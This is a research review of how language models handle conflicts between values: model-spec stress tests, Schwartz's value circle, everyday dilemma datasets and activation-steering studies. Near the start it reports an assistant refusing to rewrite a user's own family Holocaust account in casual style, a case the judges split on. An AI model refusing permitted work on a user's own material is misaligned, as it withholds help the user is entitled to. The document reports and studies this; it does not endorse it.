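Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for requests that model specifications fail to settle. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 pairs at random, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. Twelve models answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it). The answers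 diverged substantially for more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow the Model Spec. Three language models judged whether these five models' replies complied with it. A majority of the judges found that all five replies violated the spec in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues often found that the instruction to assume the best intentions conflicted with the safety rules, much as it did in the fireworks request.

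The judges disagreed about autonomy. One user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis for friends on social media, and the assistant refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal, citing the passage that lets an assistant push back for the user's own good. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the account was the user's own material and the purpose was legitimate. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of replies. The judges could also disagree about the food-truck case, because the text lets an assistant object but does not specify how insistently.

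A researcher who posts as Tim on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, used the study's data to test how well a model's general priorities predict its choices. He ranked each model's values using part of the data, then used the ranking to predict the choices he had left out. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that o4-mini's choices depended much more on the situation than Grok-4's, which largely followed a fixed ranking.

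### Twelve pairs of opposites

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took its value pairs directly from Schwartz's circle. Four of the 12 pairs set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence. The other eight set self-direction, stimulation or hedonism against security, conformity or tradition. The researchers wrote three scenario templates for each pair, one each for public, professional and personal life. GPT-4o turned the 36 templates into 1,440 questions, with five stories per template in each version of the test. In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance of data to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction.

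Ten models answered, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 6 on how much it sounded like someone who holds a given value as a core principle. Its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.75, about as closely as the raters' scores correlated with each other. The researchers then centred the scores, so a positive score is above that model's own average.

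The models had also filled in a 40-item questionnaire, based on Schwartz's, in which they rated how well descriptions of people matched their own guidelines. Some values had higher priority in concrete conflicts than in the questionnaire, and others had lower priority.

| Value | Average change | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
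| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities. The shift only partly follows Schwartz's circle. Self-direction rose while conformity, its opposite, fell, as the circle predicts. But tradition, which is also opposite self-direction, rose more than any other value, and benevolence and universalism moved in different directions although they are neighbours. The choice of scenarios may explain some of this, because a value's score depends on how attractive its side looked in a handful of them.

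In another version of the test, the researchers gave the models roles, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist discussing the surveillance proposal. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Value | Role that favours the value | No role | Role that favours the opposing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1.85 | 1.30 | −0.33 |
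| Security | 2.30 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| Conformity | 1.72 | 0.86 | −0.94 |
| Benevolence | 2.29 | 2.07 | −0.59 |
| Universalism | 1.97 | 1.90 | −0.82 |
| Achievement | 1.40 | −0.66 | −1.05 |
| Power | 1.34 | −1.69 | −1.86 |

In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest with the favourable role and lowest with the unfavourable one. The balance between autonomy and protection therefore depends heavily on the role that a developer or user assigns. This result is weak evidence about the circle, because the role determines which side the model argues for. Two roles on opposite sides of a conflict between benevolence and universalism would probably have had a similar effect.

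The scores without a role are more informative. The models could easily choose between power and universalism because they expressed one strongly and the other hardly at all. Self-direction, security and conformity all scored above average. The models only had to say what the people in the story should do and why, so they could try to serve both sides. In Tetlock's terms, assistants should find it hard to choose between autonomy and protection, despite their distance on the circle, because both have high priority.

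When the researchers forbade compromise and demanded an immediate decision, security rose in priority in all ten models and self-direction fell in seven. But when the researchers invited the models to criticise self-direction in the abstract, all ten assessed it neutrally or favourably on average. A model may therefore defend autonomy in principle but give it up for protection in an emergency.

One can also correlate the scores across models, as Schwartz does across people. Without roles, self-direction correlated with security at −0.51 and with conformity at −0.38, while benevolence and universalism correlated at 0.40. All three signs match the circle, but ten models are too few to rely on. The correlation between self-direction and security has a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to 0.18, and excluding Qwen3-Max weakens it to −0.23. The design also makes a negative correlation between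 these two values more likely, because a reply that sides with surveillance gains points for security and tends to lose them for self-direction.

All 12 pairs join opposite values, so the study cannot show that neighbouring values conflict less. The researchers assumed that opposites conflict and built the scenarios to make them do so. Comparing opposites with neighbours would require a matching set of neighbouring pairs, such as benevolence and universalism, in the same three settings, and a measure of how often a reply served both values. If neighbours were just as hard to reconcile, the circle would be a poor guide to conflicts in assistants' choices, even though the opposites conflicted as predicted.

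### Sixteen pairs chosen without the circle

Che and Wu chose ten principles of the kinds found in developers' documents, without using Schwartz's theory, and wrote requests for 16 pairs of them. The table places each principle by its definition and gives alternatives where the definition allows more than one placement.

| Principle | Definition, shortened | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Being truthful and open about uncertainty | Benevolence |
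| Transparency | Being open about limits and omissions | Benevolence |
| Helpfulness | Solving the user's stated task effectively | Benevolence, or achievement |
| Wellbeing | Protecting long-term wellbeing over immediate wants | Benevolence, or security |
| Non-manipulation | Avoiding manipulative pressure and exploitation of emotions | Benevolence |
| Fairness | Treating people consistently and without unjust bias | Universalism |
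| Harmlessness | Avoiding physical, psychological, cyber or social harm | Universalism, or conformity or security |
| Privacy | Protecting personal or sensitive information | Security, or self-direction |
| Compliance | Following the operator's rules and policies | Conformity |
| Autonomy | Preserving user agency and informed choice | Self-direction |

The 16 pairs set:

- helpfulness against honesty, harmlessness, fairness, transparency, non-manipulation and compliance;
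- autonomy against privacy, wellbeing and harmlessness;
- honesty against wellbeing, harmlessness and privacy;
- privacy against fairness, harmlessness and wellbeing;
- non-manipulation against wellbeing.

Suppose a pair of principles counts as opposite when the two belong to opposed higher-order groups, which is essentially how Zhang, Xiao and colleagues chose their pairs. Only one pair qualifies if each principle takes the first placement listed for it. Moving harmlessness or privacy changes the count slightly.

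| Harmlessness as | Privacy as | Opposite pairs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Security | 1 (privacy–autonomy) |
| Conformity or security | Security | 2 (privacy–autonomy, harmlessness–autonomy) |
| Universalism | Self-direction | 0 |
| Conformity or security | Self-direction | 2 (harmlessness–autonomy, harmlessness–privacy) |

Privacy can reasonably be placed under either security or self-direction. Keeping a bank password secret protects the user's security, but the civil-rights activist in the surveillance scenario defends privacy as part of self-direction. Counting pairs by angle, with a threshold of 133 degrees, raises the first two rows to three pairs each, because universalism and security are far apart on the circle even though their groups are adjacent.

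The placement of helpfulness matters much more. Helpfulness is defined as "solving the user's stated task effectively", which describes competence and doesn't mention anyone's welfare, so it fits achievement at least as well as benevolence. If it is classed as achievement, its pairs with honesty, harmlessness, fairness, transparency and non-manipulation all become pairs of opposing values, and the count in the first row rises from one to six.

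Che and Wu chose the pairs themselves, so the list indicates which principles people who work on assistants expect to conflict. It doesn't measure how often those principles conflict in users' requests.

### One scale for many conflicts

The list was meant to test whether different conflicts share a structure inside a model. For each request, Che and Wu instructed the model to put one of the two principles first, then repeated the request with the opposite instruction. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each reply preserved each principle. The difference between a reply's two scores shows which principle it favored and by how much.

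The researchers then examined the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They looked for a single direction in these numbers along which each principle has a position, λ. The predicted outcome of a conflict between principles *i* and *j* is

m = (λᵢ − λⱼ)z,

where z measures how far the activations for a particular request and reply lie along the direction. A positive m means that the reply should favour *i*. This allows predictions about pairs that the researchers have left out. Suppose that honesty is 0.5 above helpfulness on the scale and wellbeing is 0.3 above helpfulness. Honesty must then be 0.2 above wellbeing, although no request that set those two against each other went into the calculation.

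Che and Wu tested such predictions on five open models. Given one reply that followed the stated priority and one that broke it, the method told them apart 69% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the model. They also shifted the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, along the predicted directions. Over eight pairs, this moved the outcome an average of 42.8 points towards the intended principle, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

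The predictions worked best for pairs that included helpfulness or autonomy and less well among protective principles such as honesty, privacy and fairness. The scale therefore seems mainly to separate doing what the user wants from protecting somebody. A circle needs two dimensions, but adding a second improved predictions very little in the two models where the researchers tried it. These results don't rule out a value circle. The list never sets helpfulness against autonomy and contains few opposite pairs, so even a model with a perfect circle might look one-dimensional on these requests.

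Another experiment by Che and Wu gives a rough check on whether opposites trade off more sharply. For ten of the pairs, they found a separate direction for each pair and measured how far the outcome moved when they pushed the model from one end to the other. Under the first placements in the table, privacy against autonomy is the only opposite pair, and its outcome moved by 85.7 points. The average was 59.0 points for the three pairs from bordering groups and 43.7 for the six within self-transcendence. The circle predicts this order, but the six pairs within self-transcendence range from 14.9 points (honesty against wellbeing) to 77.2 (non-manipulation against helpfulness), and with that much variation, one opposite pair is too few to confirm the pattern.

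Without instructions about priorities, Qwen2.5-7B favoured autonomy over wellbeing by an average of 71.6 points and over harmlessness by 32.6, so it would probably have written the food-truck letter. The model is small and the averages come from about 20 requests per pair, so newer assistants may behave differently.

### Why neighbours dominate the list

One opposite pair out of 16 looks like bad news for the circle until one counts how many opposite pairs were available. Suppose that an assistant has *a* principles in self-transcendence, *b* in self-enhancement, *c* in openness to change and *d* in conservation. The number of opposite pairs is

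ab + cd.

The first placements put seven of Che and Wu's ten principles in self-transcendence, none in self-enhancement, one in openness to change and two in conservation. Two of the 45 possible pairs are therefore opposites, privacy against autonomy and compliance against autonomy. Che and Wu list only the first as a conflict. Another 21 pairs lie within self-transcendence. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found 12 opposite pairs among Schwartz's own ten values, because his list covers the whole circle.

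The usual placement puts helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and kindness all in self-transcendence, so a is 4 and the other three numbers are zero. With no opposite pairs, any conflict between these principles must fall within self-transcendence. The best-known conflicts fall there because of which principles were chosen, regardless of how neighbouring values relate.

Developers have good reason to leave out self-enhancement, since few people want an assistant that seeks wealth, status or admiration. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing models against their developers' rules, quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, with traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. None of these is a self-enhancement value. OpenAI's Model Spec does include the goal of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, which resembles the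 value of face. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the part of the Spec setting out such goals is not a direct instruction to the model.

Selection can even hide a large difference between opposites and neighbours. If each opposite pair had a 60% chance of causing a serious conflict and every other pair had a 20% chance, Che and Wu's ten principles would produce an average of 1.2 serious conflicts between opposites and 8.6 between other principles. Almost nine in ten serious conflicts would involve principles that are not opposites, even though opposites were three times as likely to conflict.

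Autonomy is a test of this argument because it belongs to openness to change. Adding it to a list that contains protective rules should therefore produce the conflicts between opposites that the other principles lack. OpenAI does report "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm", and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the section on refusals as balancing user autonomy with precautions against harm. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues repeatedly found a similar tension when they tested the Model Spec. This evidence supports the argument only modestly, because anyone would expect freedom to conflict with protection, even without knowing Schwartz's theory.

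Two of the autonomy cases also fit less neatly. The food-truck request sets autonomy against the user's own wellbeing. These are roughly at right angles on the circle, yet they conflict once the user has heard the warning and still wants the letter. Harmlessness and autonomy are opposites only if harmlessness belongs to conservation. The argument also weakens if helpfulness is achievement, because the assistant then has a self-enhancement principle after all. The number of available opposite pairs then rises from two to eight, and many of the familiar conflicts are between opposites.

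Even if the argument is right, it explains only where the conflicts are, not whether a given pair of neighbours conflicts less often than a given pair of opposites. The random pairs in the 2025 stress test cannot show this, because the models that wrote the requests had to create a conflict between whichever two values they received. A better test would use dilemmas whose writers did not start from pairs of values.

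## Two hundred everyday dilemmas placed on the circle

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study by Eunkyu Park and colleagues of which AI advisers people prefer, contains a rough test of how often opposite values conflict when nobody arranges the conflict. To find dilemmas between opposite values, the researchers had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, label the values at stake in 200 requests for advice. About a quarter of the requests involved a conflict between opposite values. Random pairing would produce roughly the same share, so the low figure is weaker evidence against the circle than it first appears.

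### How the dilemmas got their values

The 200 requests come from *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing how well language models reason. Its everyday scenarios originated in *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), which gave GPT-4 actions such as eating a food one dislikes and had it build a dilemma around each. In this example, a friend has cooked the food with great care, and the guest has to decide whether to eat it anyway. GPT-4 listed the values on each side only after writing the dilemma, so it did not start from a pair of values.

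Half of the 200 dilemmas are short, with a median of 353 characters, and half are long, with a median of 1,611. To produce longer versions, the MoReBench team asked a model to make the choice very hard by adding conflicting loyalties, professional or legal risks and time pressure. Specialists in moral philosophy then listed what good reasoning about each scenario should cover, including what the dilemma is about. One entry describes a tension between refilling a filter shared with housemates and getting to work on time.

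GPT-5.5 and Claude read each dilemma with these entries and named, for each side, the value that most directly motivates choosing it. They chose from nine values, because Park and colleagues left out hedonism, which lies between two higher-order groups. A dilemma counted as opposite if its two values came from opposed higher-order groups.

GPT-5.5 identified opposing higher-order groups in 57 of the 200 dilemmas and Claude in 49. Their results matched on 172, meaning that both identified the same opposing pair or neither identified one.

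| | Claude: opposite | Claude: not opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: opposite | 39 | 18 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5: not opposite | 10 | 133 | 143 |
| Total | 49 | 151 | 200 |

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67. This is respectable, but the models mostly agreed on dilemmas that neither called opposite. At least one model called 67 of the 200 dilemmas (33.5%) opposite, but both did so for only 39 (19.5%).

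Park and colleagues kept only opposite pairs because their experiment separately varied which option the advice recommended and which value it appealed to. For example, when a friend's birthday party clashes with preparing for a presentation at work, an adviser can recommend the party by appealing to care for the friend, or by arguing that handling both commitments shows discipline and builds a reputation. The researchers wanted each value to clearly favour a different option, and they expected replies based on neighbouring values to be hard to tell apart. They also required both models to assign the same two values, rate the fit as high, and classify the dilemma as everyday and open to reasonable disagreement. Only 18 dilemmas met all these conditions, and the experiment used eight of them.

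This makes sense for their purpose, but it means the experiment itself can't compare opposites with neighbours. The 12 opposite pairs of Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had the same limitation. The labels for all 200 dilemmas are more useful here.

### What chance would produce

The paper does not compare its counts with a baseline, but assuming that every pair of values is equally likely gives a rough one. Nine values form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. Four pairs combine a self-transcendence value with a self-enhancement value (2 × 2), and six combine an openness to change value with a conservation value (2 × 3). On that assumption, 10 in 36 dilemmas, or 27.8%, would involve opposite values. GPT-5.5 put the share at 28.5% and Claude put it at 24.5%.

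With 200 dilemmas, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Both are consistent with the baseline, so they don't show that opposites are especially common in dilemmas, though the true rate could be a few points above or below the baseline. The instructions also allowed a model to name the same value for both sides. If each side received one of the nine values at random, the baseline would be 20/81, or 24.7%, which hardly changes the comparison.

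A more serious problem is that some values appear far more often than others. Among pairs that are not opposites, the most common was benevolence against security, with 42 dilemmas, followed by benevolence against self-direction and benevolence against universalism, with 22 each. Benevolence therefore appears in at least 86 dilemmas, or 43%. If all pairs were equally likely, it would appear in 22%, because it belongs to 8 of the 36 possible pairs.

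A better baseline would keep each value's observed frequency and randomise only which values meet. Let T, E, O and C be the shares of all sides whose value belongs to self-transcendence, self-enhancement, openness to change and conservation, and let pᵢ be the share of a single value. If two different values meet at random, the expected share of opposite dilemmas is

2(TE + OC) / (1 − Σpᵢ²).

The denominator excludes cases in which both sides of a dilemma would have the same value. The paper gives too few counts to fill in the formula, but invented shares that fit the published ones can illustrate it. Suppose that benevolence has 30% of the sides, security 18%, self-direction 15%, universalism 12%, conformity and achievement 8% each, tradition 4%, power 3% and stimulation 2%. The chance baseline is then 23.6%, and both models found opposites slightly more often than that. If security and achievement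 each had 13% instead, the baseline would be 26.4%, with one model's observed rate above it and the other's below.

The answer depends heavily on how common achievement and power are, because a dilemma about caring for someone counts as an opposite pair only if ambition or status is on the other side. Instead of guessing, researchers with the full set of labels could shuffle each model's 400 labels among the dilemmas thousands of times and count the opposite pairs after each shuffle.

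### Which values met instead

Park and colleagues write that the remaining dilemmas set "neighboring values" against each other. Benevolence and universalism are neighbors, but benevolence and security, the most common pair, are not. The table gives the distances on both versions of the circle, assuming the values are equally spaced. For benevolence, distances on the finer version start from its caring part.

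| Pair | Dilemmas | Ten-value circle | 19-value circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and security | 42 | 108° | 95° (societal) or 114° (personal) |
| Benevolence and self-direction | 22 | 72° | 95° (thought) or 114° (action) |
| Benevolence and universalism | 22 | 36° | 38° (concern) |

Benevolence and security are roughly at right angles on the circle, so the cosine rule predicts almost no relation between them. Half of the 36 possible pairs are like this, neither adjacent nor opposite. Calling all of these pairs neighbours makes the conflicting values look closer together than they are.

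The wording of the instructions may have added to the number of such dilemmas. It described security as safety, stability and order "for oneself and one's family", and benevolence as care for close others, including family. A parent who turns down an art residency to keep paying for their children's education could be acting on either. The models labelled the parent's motive security, which is opposite self-direction on the circle. If they had labelled it benevolence, the dilemma would not have counted as a conflict between opposites.

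The 22 dilemmas between benevolence and universalism bear most directly on assistants, because helpfulness and harmlessness usually fall under these two values. They set care for one person against fairness to everyone. If all pairs were equally likely, each would have about 5.6 of the 200 dilemmas, and this pair has about four times that. The popularity of benevolence may explain most of the excess, since the first set of invented shares above predicts 17 or 18 such dilemmas. Still, conflicts between these two neighbours on the circle make up about a tenth of the collection.

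The three most common pairs are also made up of the four values that mattered most to the participants. Park and colleagues measured the value priorities of their 121 participants with a 21-item questionnaire. Universalism, benevolence, security and self-direction had the highest centred scores, from +0.70 down to +0.42, while achievement and power scored −0.76 and −0.73. Tetlock's model predicts something like this, because a choice is hardest when both values matter to the person. The participants did not write the dilemmas, so the match may be a coincidence or reflect how GPT-4 represents what people care about. But it suggests that which conflicts people experience as dilemmas may depend more on how important the values are to them than on how far apart the values are on the circle.

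### Labels that slip to the next value

Language models often mistake a value for its neighbour. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 models name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models chose the expected value 68% of the time. Adjacent values accounted for 50.9% of their 6,153 errors, about twice the 24.4% expected from each model's general tendency to choose certain labels. Opposite values accounted for 6.4%, against an expected 10.8%.

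Some of the errors went mostly in one direction. The models labeled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9%, and they labeled conformity as security in 16.5% but security as conformity in only 1.9%. If GPT-5.5 and Claude make the same errors, they will have overcounted benevolence and security. Some of the 42 dilemmas between benevolence and security may then be between benevolence and conformity, which are closer together on the circle, or between universalism and security, which are farther apart.

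Confusing universalism with benevolence, or conformity with security, would not change the number of opposite dilemmas, because the values in each pair belong to the same higher-order group. However, 55.5% of the errors that Chetvergov and colleagues recorded crossed from one group to another. Reading security as power, another common mistake, would turn a dilemma between benevolence and security into an opposite one. Chetvergov and colleagues' models put a text in the right group 82% of the time. If a model with this accuracy labelled the two sides of a dilemma independently, it would get both groups right about 67% of the time.

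GPT-5.5 and Claude probably did better than that, since they had a short description of each value and the specialists' account of the dilemma. The models in the Russian study had only the names of the values, listed in the order of the circle, so a model that picked the next name on the list would have seemed to confuse neighbours. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) reports that models sorting sentences into the 19 values also tended to confuse nearby values, but less strongly. After an adjustment for how often each value occurred, the ten pairs that the models confused most were 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 by chance. People also find the task difficult. Two annotators working independently chose the same value for only 62% of the Russian texts.

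Even better raters would have had to choose one value per side, though an option can serve several. Staying home from the birthday party may be a way to impress at work, but Park and colleagues also wrote a reply that recommends it out of care for the friend, who deserves a guest with some energy left. Human readers identified the intended value in 88% of replies like this one, which defend an option with the value assigned to the other side. The labels record the most obvious motive for each option, and a person facing the dilemma may have a different one.

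### Questions people really asked

The collection only approximates the dilemmas people face. Chiu, Jiang and Choi compared it with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked the three most similar dilemmas for each post and judged about half of the 90 pairs to be real matches. They also drew 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, so the mix of topics doesn't show what people ask about most.

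Which values conflict most often depends on the kinds of dilemmas sampled. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the core value behind each option in its own words, and the researchers grouped the results into 33 broader values and then into four that roughly match Schwartz's higher-order groups. In the forums for men, women and friendship, security often conflicted with connection, respect or commitment, which resembles the conflict between benevolence and security in the 200 dilemmas. In the careers forum, the most common conflict was between stability and growth, which correspond to conservation and openness to change, opposites on Schwartz's circle.

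How often opposite values conflict therefore depends on what people ask about, and a collection with more questions about jobs would probably contain more of these conflicts. Chen and colleagues also had a model name one value per option, so their study has the same weakness. But their posts came from people, and the conflict between security and close relationships was again among the most common.

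### Whose dilemma it is

In the 200 dilemmas, the person asking faces the conflict. The guest has to choose between eating the disliked dinner and risking the friend's feelings, but an assistant advising the guest can be helpful, honest, harmless and kind whichever option it recommends. The labels are therefore weak evidence of how often the assistant's own principles conflict. The usual placement also puts no two of those four principles opposite each other on the circle.

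Honesty is especially hard to find in these data because none of the nine descriptions mentions it. However, Park and colleagues wrote one situation for a later part of their experiment that closely resembles the case of the proud writer. A man's younger cousin proudly shows him an art project for a contest and asks what he honestly thinks, and he can see flaws that a judge will notice. The researchers classed this as benevolence against achievement, presumably because criticism could help the cousin win. The conflict is therefore between opposites if one labels the honest answer by what it might achieve, but within benevolence, on the usual placement, if one labels it by its motive.

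*MoReBench* also contains more suitable scenarios, about 41% of the total, in which an AI itself has to decide what to do. Park and colleagues left these out because they were studying advice. In one, an AI coach at a chess academy notices that its best students hardly think for themselves any more. It can give them fewer hints, but their families chose the academy for this kind of help. Doing what users want then conflicts with protecting their long-term interests, and developers ask assistants to do both.

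Researchers could label these scenarios in the same way, preferably with human raters and several values per side. The labels would show which pairs of principles conflict in hard cases, but not how often a pair conflicts when both principles apply. Measuring that would also require ordinary requests in which an assistant served both without difficulty, and a collection of dilemmas leaves those out. Even a complete count would measure only how often principles conflict in particular choices, not whether the motivations behind them are opposed.

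## Is there a value circle inside language models?

A dilemma can set two values against each other no matter who faces it. The value circle also describes which motives tend to go together in a person, so it applies to AI only if models have a comparable structure. A language model has no body or friends, but it has learned from a vast amount of text by people who have both and may have picked up the structure from them.

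### Knowledge, profile and motives

A model could have something like the circle in three senses. It could encode how values go together in people. It could have a stable profile, meaning value priorities of its own that stay much the same across topics and wordings. Or it could have competing motives, so that pursuing one gets in the way of another.

Suppose an actor fills in a value questionnaire 19 times, each time as a character devoted to a different one of the 19 values. He rates nature and equality high and wealth low as an environmental campaigner, and does the reverse as a banker who lives for money. His answers will probably form a good circle, but they show only what he knows about people. We would have to see how he answers as himself, on different days and about different subjects, to learn his own priorities. We would also have to watch what he gives up when he can't have everything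 he wants to find out whether his motives compete.

### Answers in character

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave six models almost the same task as the actor. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and four open models answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt only asked how much each description was like the model. The other four also told the model whom to answer as. The researchers mapped the correlations between values and measured each map's distance from a human map based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, where 0 is a perfect match.

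| Prompt | Distance from the human map, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A character sketch written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| A person devoted to one value | 0.10–0.23 |

The last prompt named only one value, such as obeying all rules and laws, and the models had to infer the rest. In five of the six models, average scores fell roughly along a sine curve with distance around the circle from the named value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit understanding of how human values are structured. The training data presumably also included descriptions of Schwartz's theory, so some of this may be explicit recall. Either way, the result is good evidence of knowledge, the first of the three senses.

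The poor results with the basic prompt are only weak evidence against a value circle, because this prompt could hardly have revealed one even if the model had it. Asking one model the same questions 300 times is like asking one person 300 times. The answers barely varied, and without variation there are no meaningful correlations. The prompt also produced some odd priorities, with GPT-4 ranking compliance with rules first and caring 18th, whereas people on average rank caring first and compliance with rules 16th.

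### Finding a direction for each value

Questionnaires capture only what a model writes. Activation steering lets researchers examine and change the activations that lead to it. In the simplest version, they collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one that expresses a value and one that does not. They average the activations for each kind of answer, then subtract the average for answers without the value from the average for answers with it. The result is a list of numbers called a direction. Adding this direction to the activations while the model answers a new question makes the value more prominent in the answer, without retraining.

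Researchers can compare two directions by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. If a model represents values as Schwartz arranged them, neighbouring values should have similar directions.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus "universalism: objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased view. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. Nearly 97% of the questions came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The arguments came from sources such as newspaper editorials and political discussions. A language model wrote the neutral answers for the questions from this collection. The researchers sampled 200 questions per value to find and test its direction. They then centred the directions by subtracting the average of all 20 from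 each, as others do with people's ratings.

With 20 equally spaced values, each step around the circle is 18 degrees. The predicted similarity of two values *k* steps apart is therefore

cos(k × 18°).

| Pair | Steps apart | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring) and universalism (concern) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Benevolence (caring) and universalism (objectivity) | 4 | 0.31 |
| Conformity (interpersonal) and universalism (objectivity) | 7 | −0.59 |
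| Self-direction (action) and conformity (rules) | 10 | −1 |

The first pair matches the usual placement of helpfulness and harmlessness. Abootorabi and colleagues put these two values side by side, but the 2012 order has dependability between them, which would lower the prediction to 0.81. The next two rows concern honesty and kindness. If honesty is the pursuit of truth, the circle makes it mildly compatible with caring for someone but moderately opposed to trying not to upset them.

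### How closely the directions match

The researchers used a rank correlation to compare predicted and measured similarities for all 190 pairs of values. The correlation is 1 if values that are closer on the circle always have more similar directions, and 0 if there is no relation. They tested seven steering methods on two versions of Qwen3.5-9B: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has also learned to follow requests.

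| Method | Source of the direction | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Differences in activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Differences in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Differences in activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Differences in activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| No steering | Unmodified activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | Effect on answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
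| OPT | Effect on answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Effect on answers | 0.03 | −0.06 |

CAA subtracts one set of average activations from another. SAS does something similar after breaking the activations down into simpler features. The last three methods instead search for a change that makes the model more likely to choose the desired answers, so the direction they find may not be how the model represents the value.

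On the base model, these three methods still raised the share of value-expressing answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 for the other four. Training or steering a model to act more in line with a value can therefore work in ways that have little to do with the circle. Warmth training may be an example, since it made models sound more caring but made their answers less reliable.

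Even in the best result, for SAS, the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity between pairs of values (the linear correlation was also 0.51, and its square is 0.26). After instruction tuning, it accounts for 11%. So we can't infer from the overall correlation that a particular pair, such as benevolence and universalism, is as similar as the circle predicts.

Human data fit the circle only approximately, so a perfect match is too much to expect from a language model. A fair comparison would run human ratings through the same calculation, with 20 values, equal steps and a rank correlation over 190 pairs. Until someone does this, it is hard to say whether 0.51 is nearly as high as the human result or much lower.

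Some of the match may also come from the crowdworkers, who could give one argument several labels. An argument for free school meals, for example, might count as both caring and concern. Two directions based partly on the same arguments will be similar whatever the model has learned about values. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.22 to 0.12 for unmodified activations. Fresh examples and paraphrases made much less difference. The methods based on activations still did clearly better than those based on answers, but only about half of the new sample had a single label, so overlap may explain some of the remaining match.

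### Comparison with a random circle

The reported p-value for the best result is below 10⁻¹³, but it treats the 190 pairs as independent. The pairs all come from the same 20 directions, so one unusual direction affects 19 of them. A better test would shuffle the order of the 20 values thousands of times and count how often a random circle matches the directions as well as Schwartz's does. Random circles would probably reach a correlation of 0.5 very rarely, so the main result should hold. A correlation of 0.2, like those from three methods on the instruction-tuned model, is much more likely to be due to chance.

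Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, compared Schwartz's order with a random circle in a different task, detecting the 19 values in sentences. They adjusted a trained classifier's final choice of labels to favour combinations of neighbouring values and discourage combinations of opposites. A score measured how badly the classifier's mistakes fitted the circle. Schwartz's order lowered this score from 0.563 to 0.548, while a random order left it almost unchanged.

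This is weaker support for the circle than it seems, because the cost score uses Schwartz's distances. A method that discourages combinations of opposites should make fewer mistakes involving opposites. The adjustment changed only about 2.5% of sentences and did not make the labels measurably more accurate. When Yeste and Rosso built the circle into the classifier's training instead, a random order helped as much as the real one. Their classifier also detects values in text, so the results don't show what any model values. Still, the random order is a useful control that studies of steering should adopt.

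### What instruction tuning changes

AI assistants are instruction-tuned, so the drop from 0.51 to 0.33 matters more for them than the higher figure. All seven methods gave lower correlations after tuning. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that tuning makes the activations preserve less of the value structure that models learn from text. If so, AI assistants may fit the circle less well than models that only continue text.

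The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one pair of models. A second measure also gives a different result. It is the average similarity of closely related values minus the average similarity of values from opposed higher-order groups. For SAS, this difference was 0.395 before tuning and 0.393 after, so the contrast between opposed groups remained even though the finer order blurred. For CAA, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26, so the result depends on the method.

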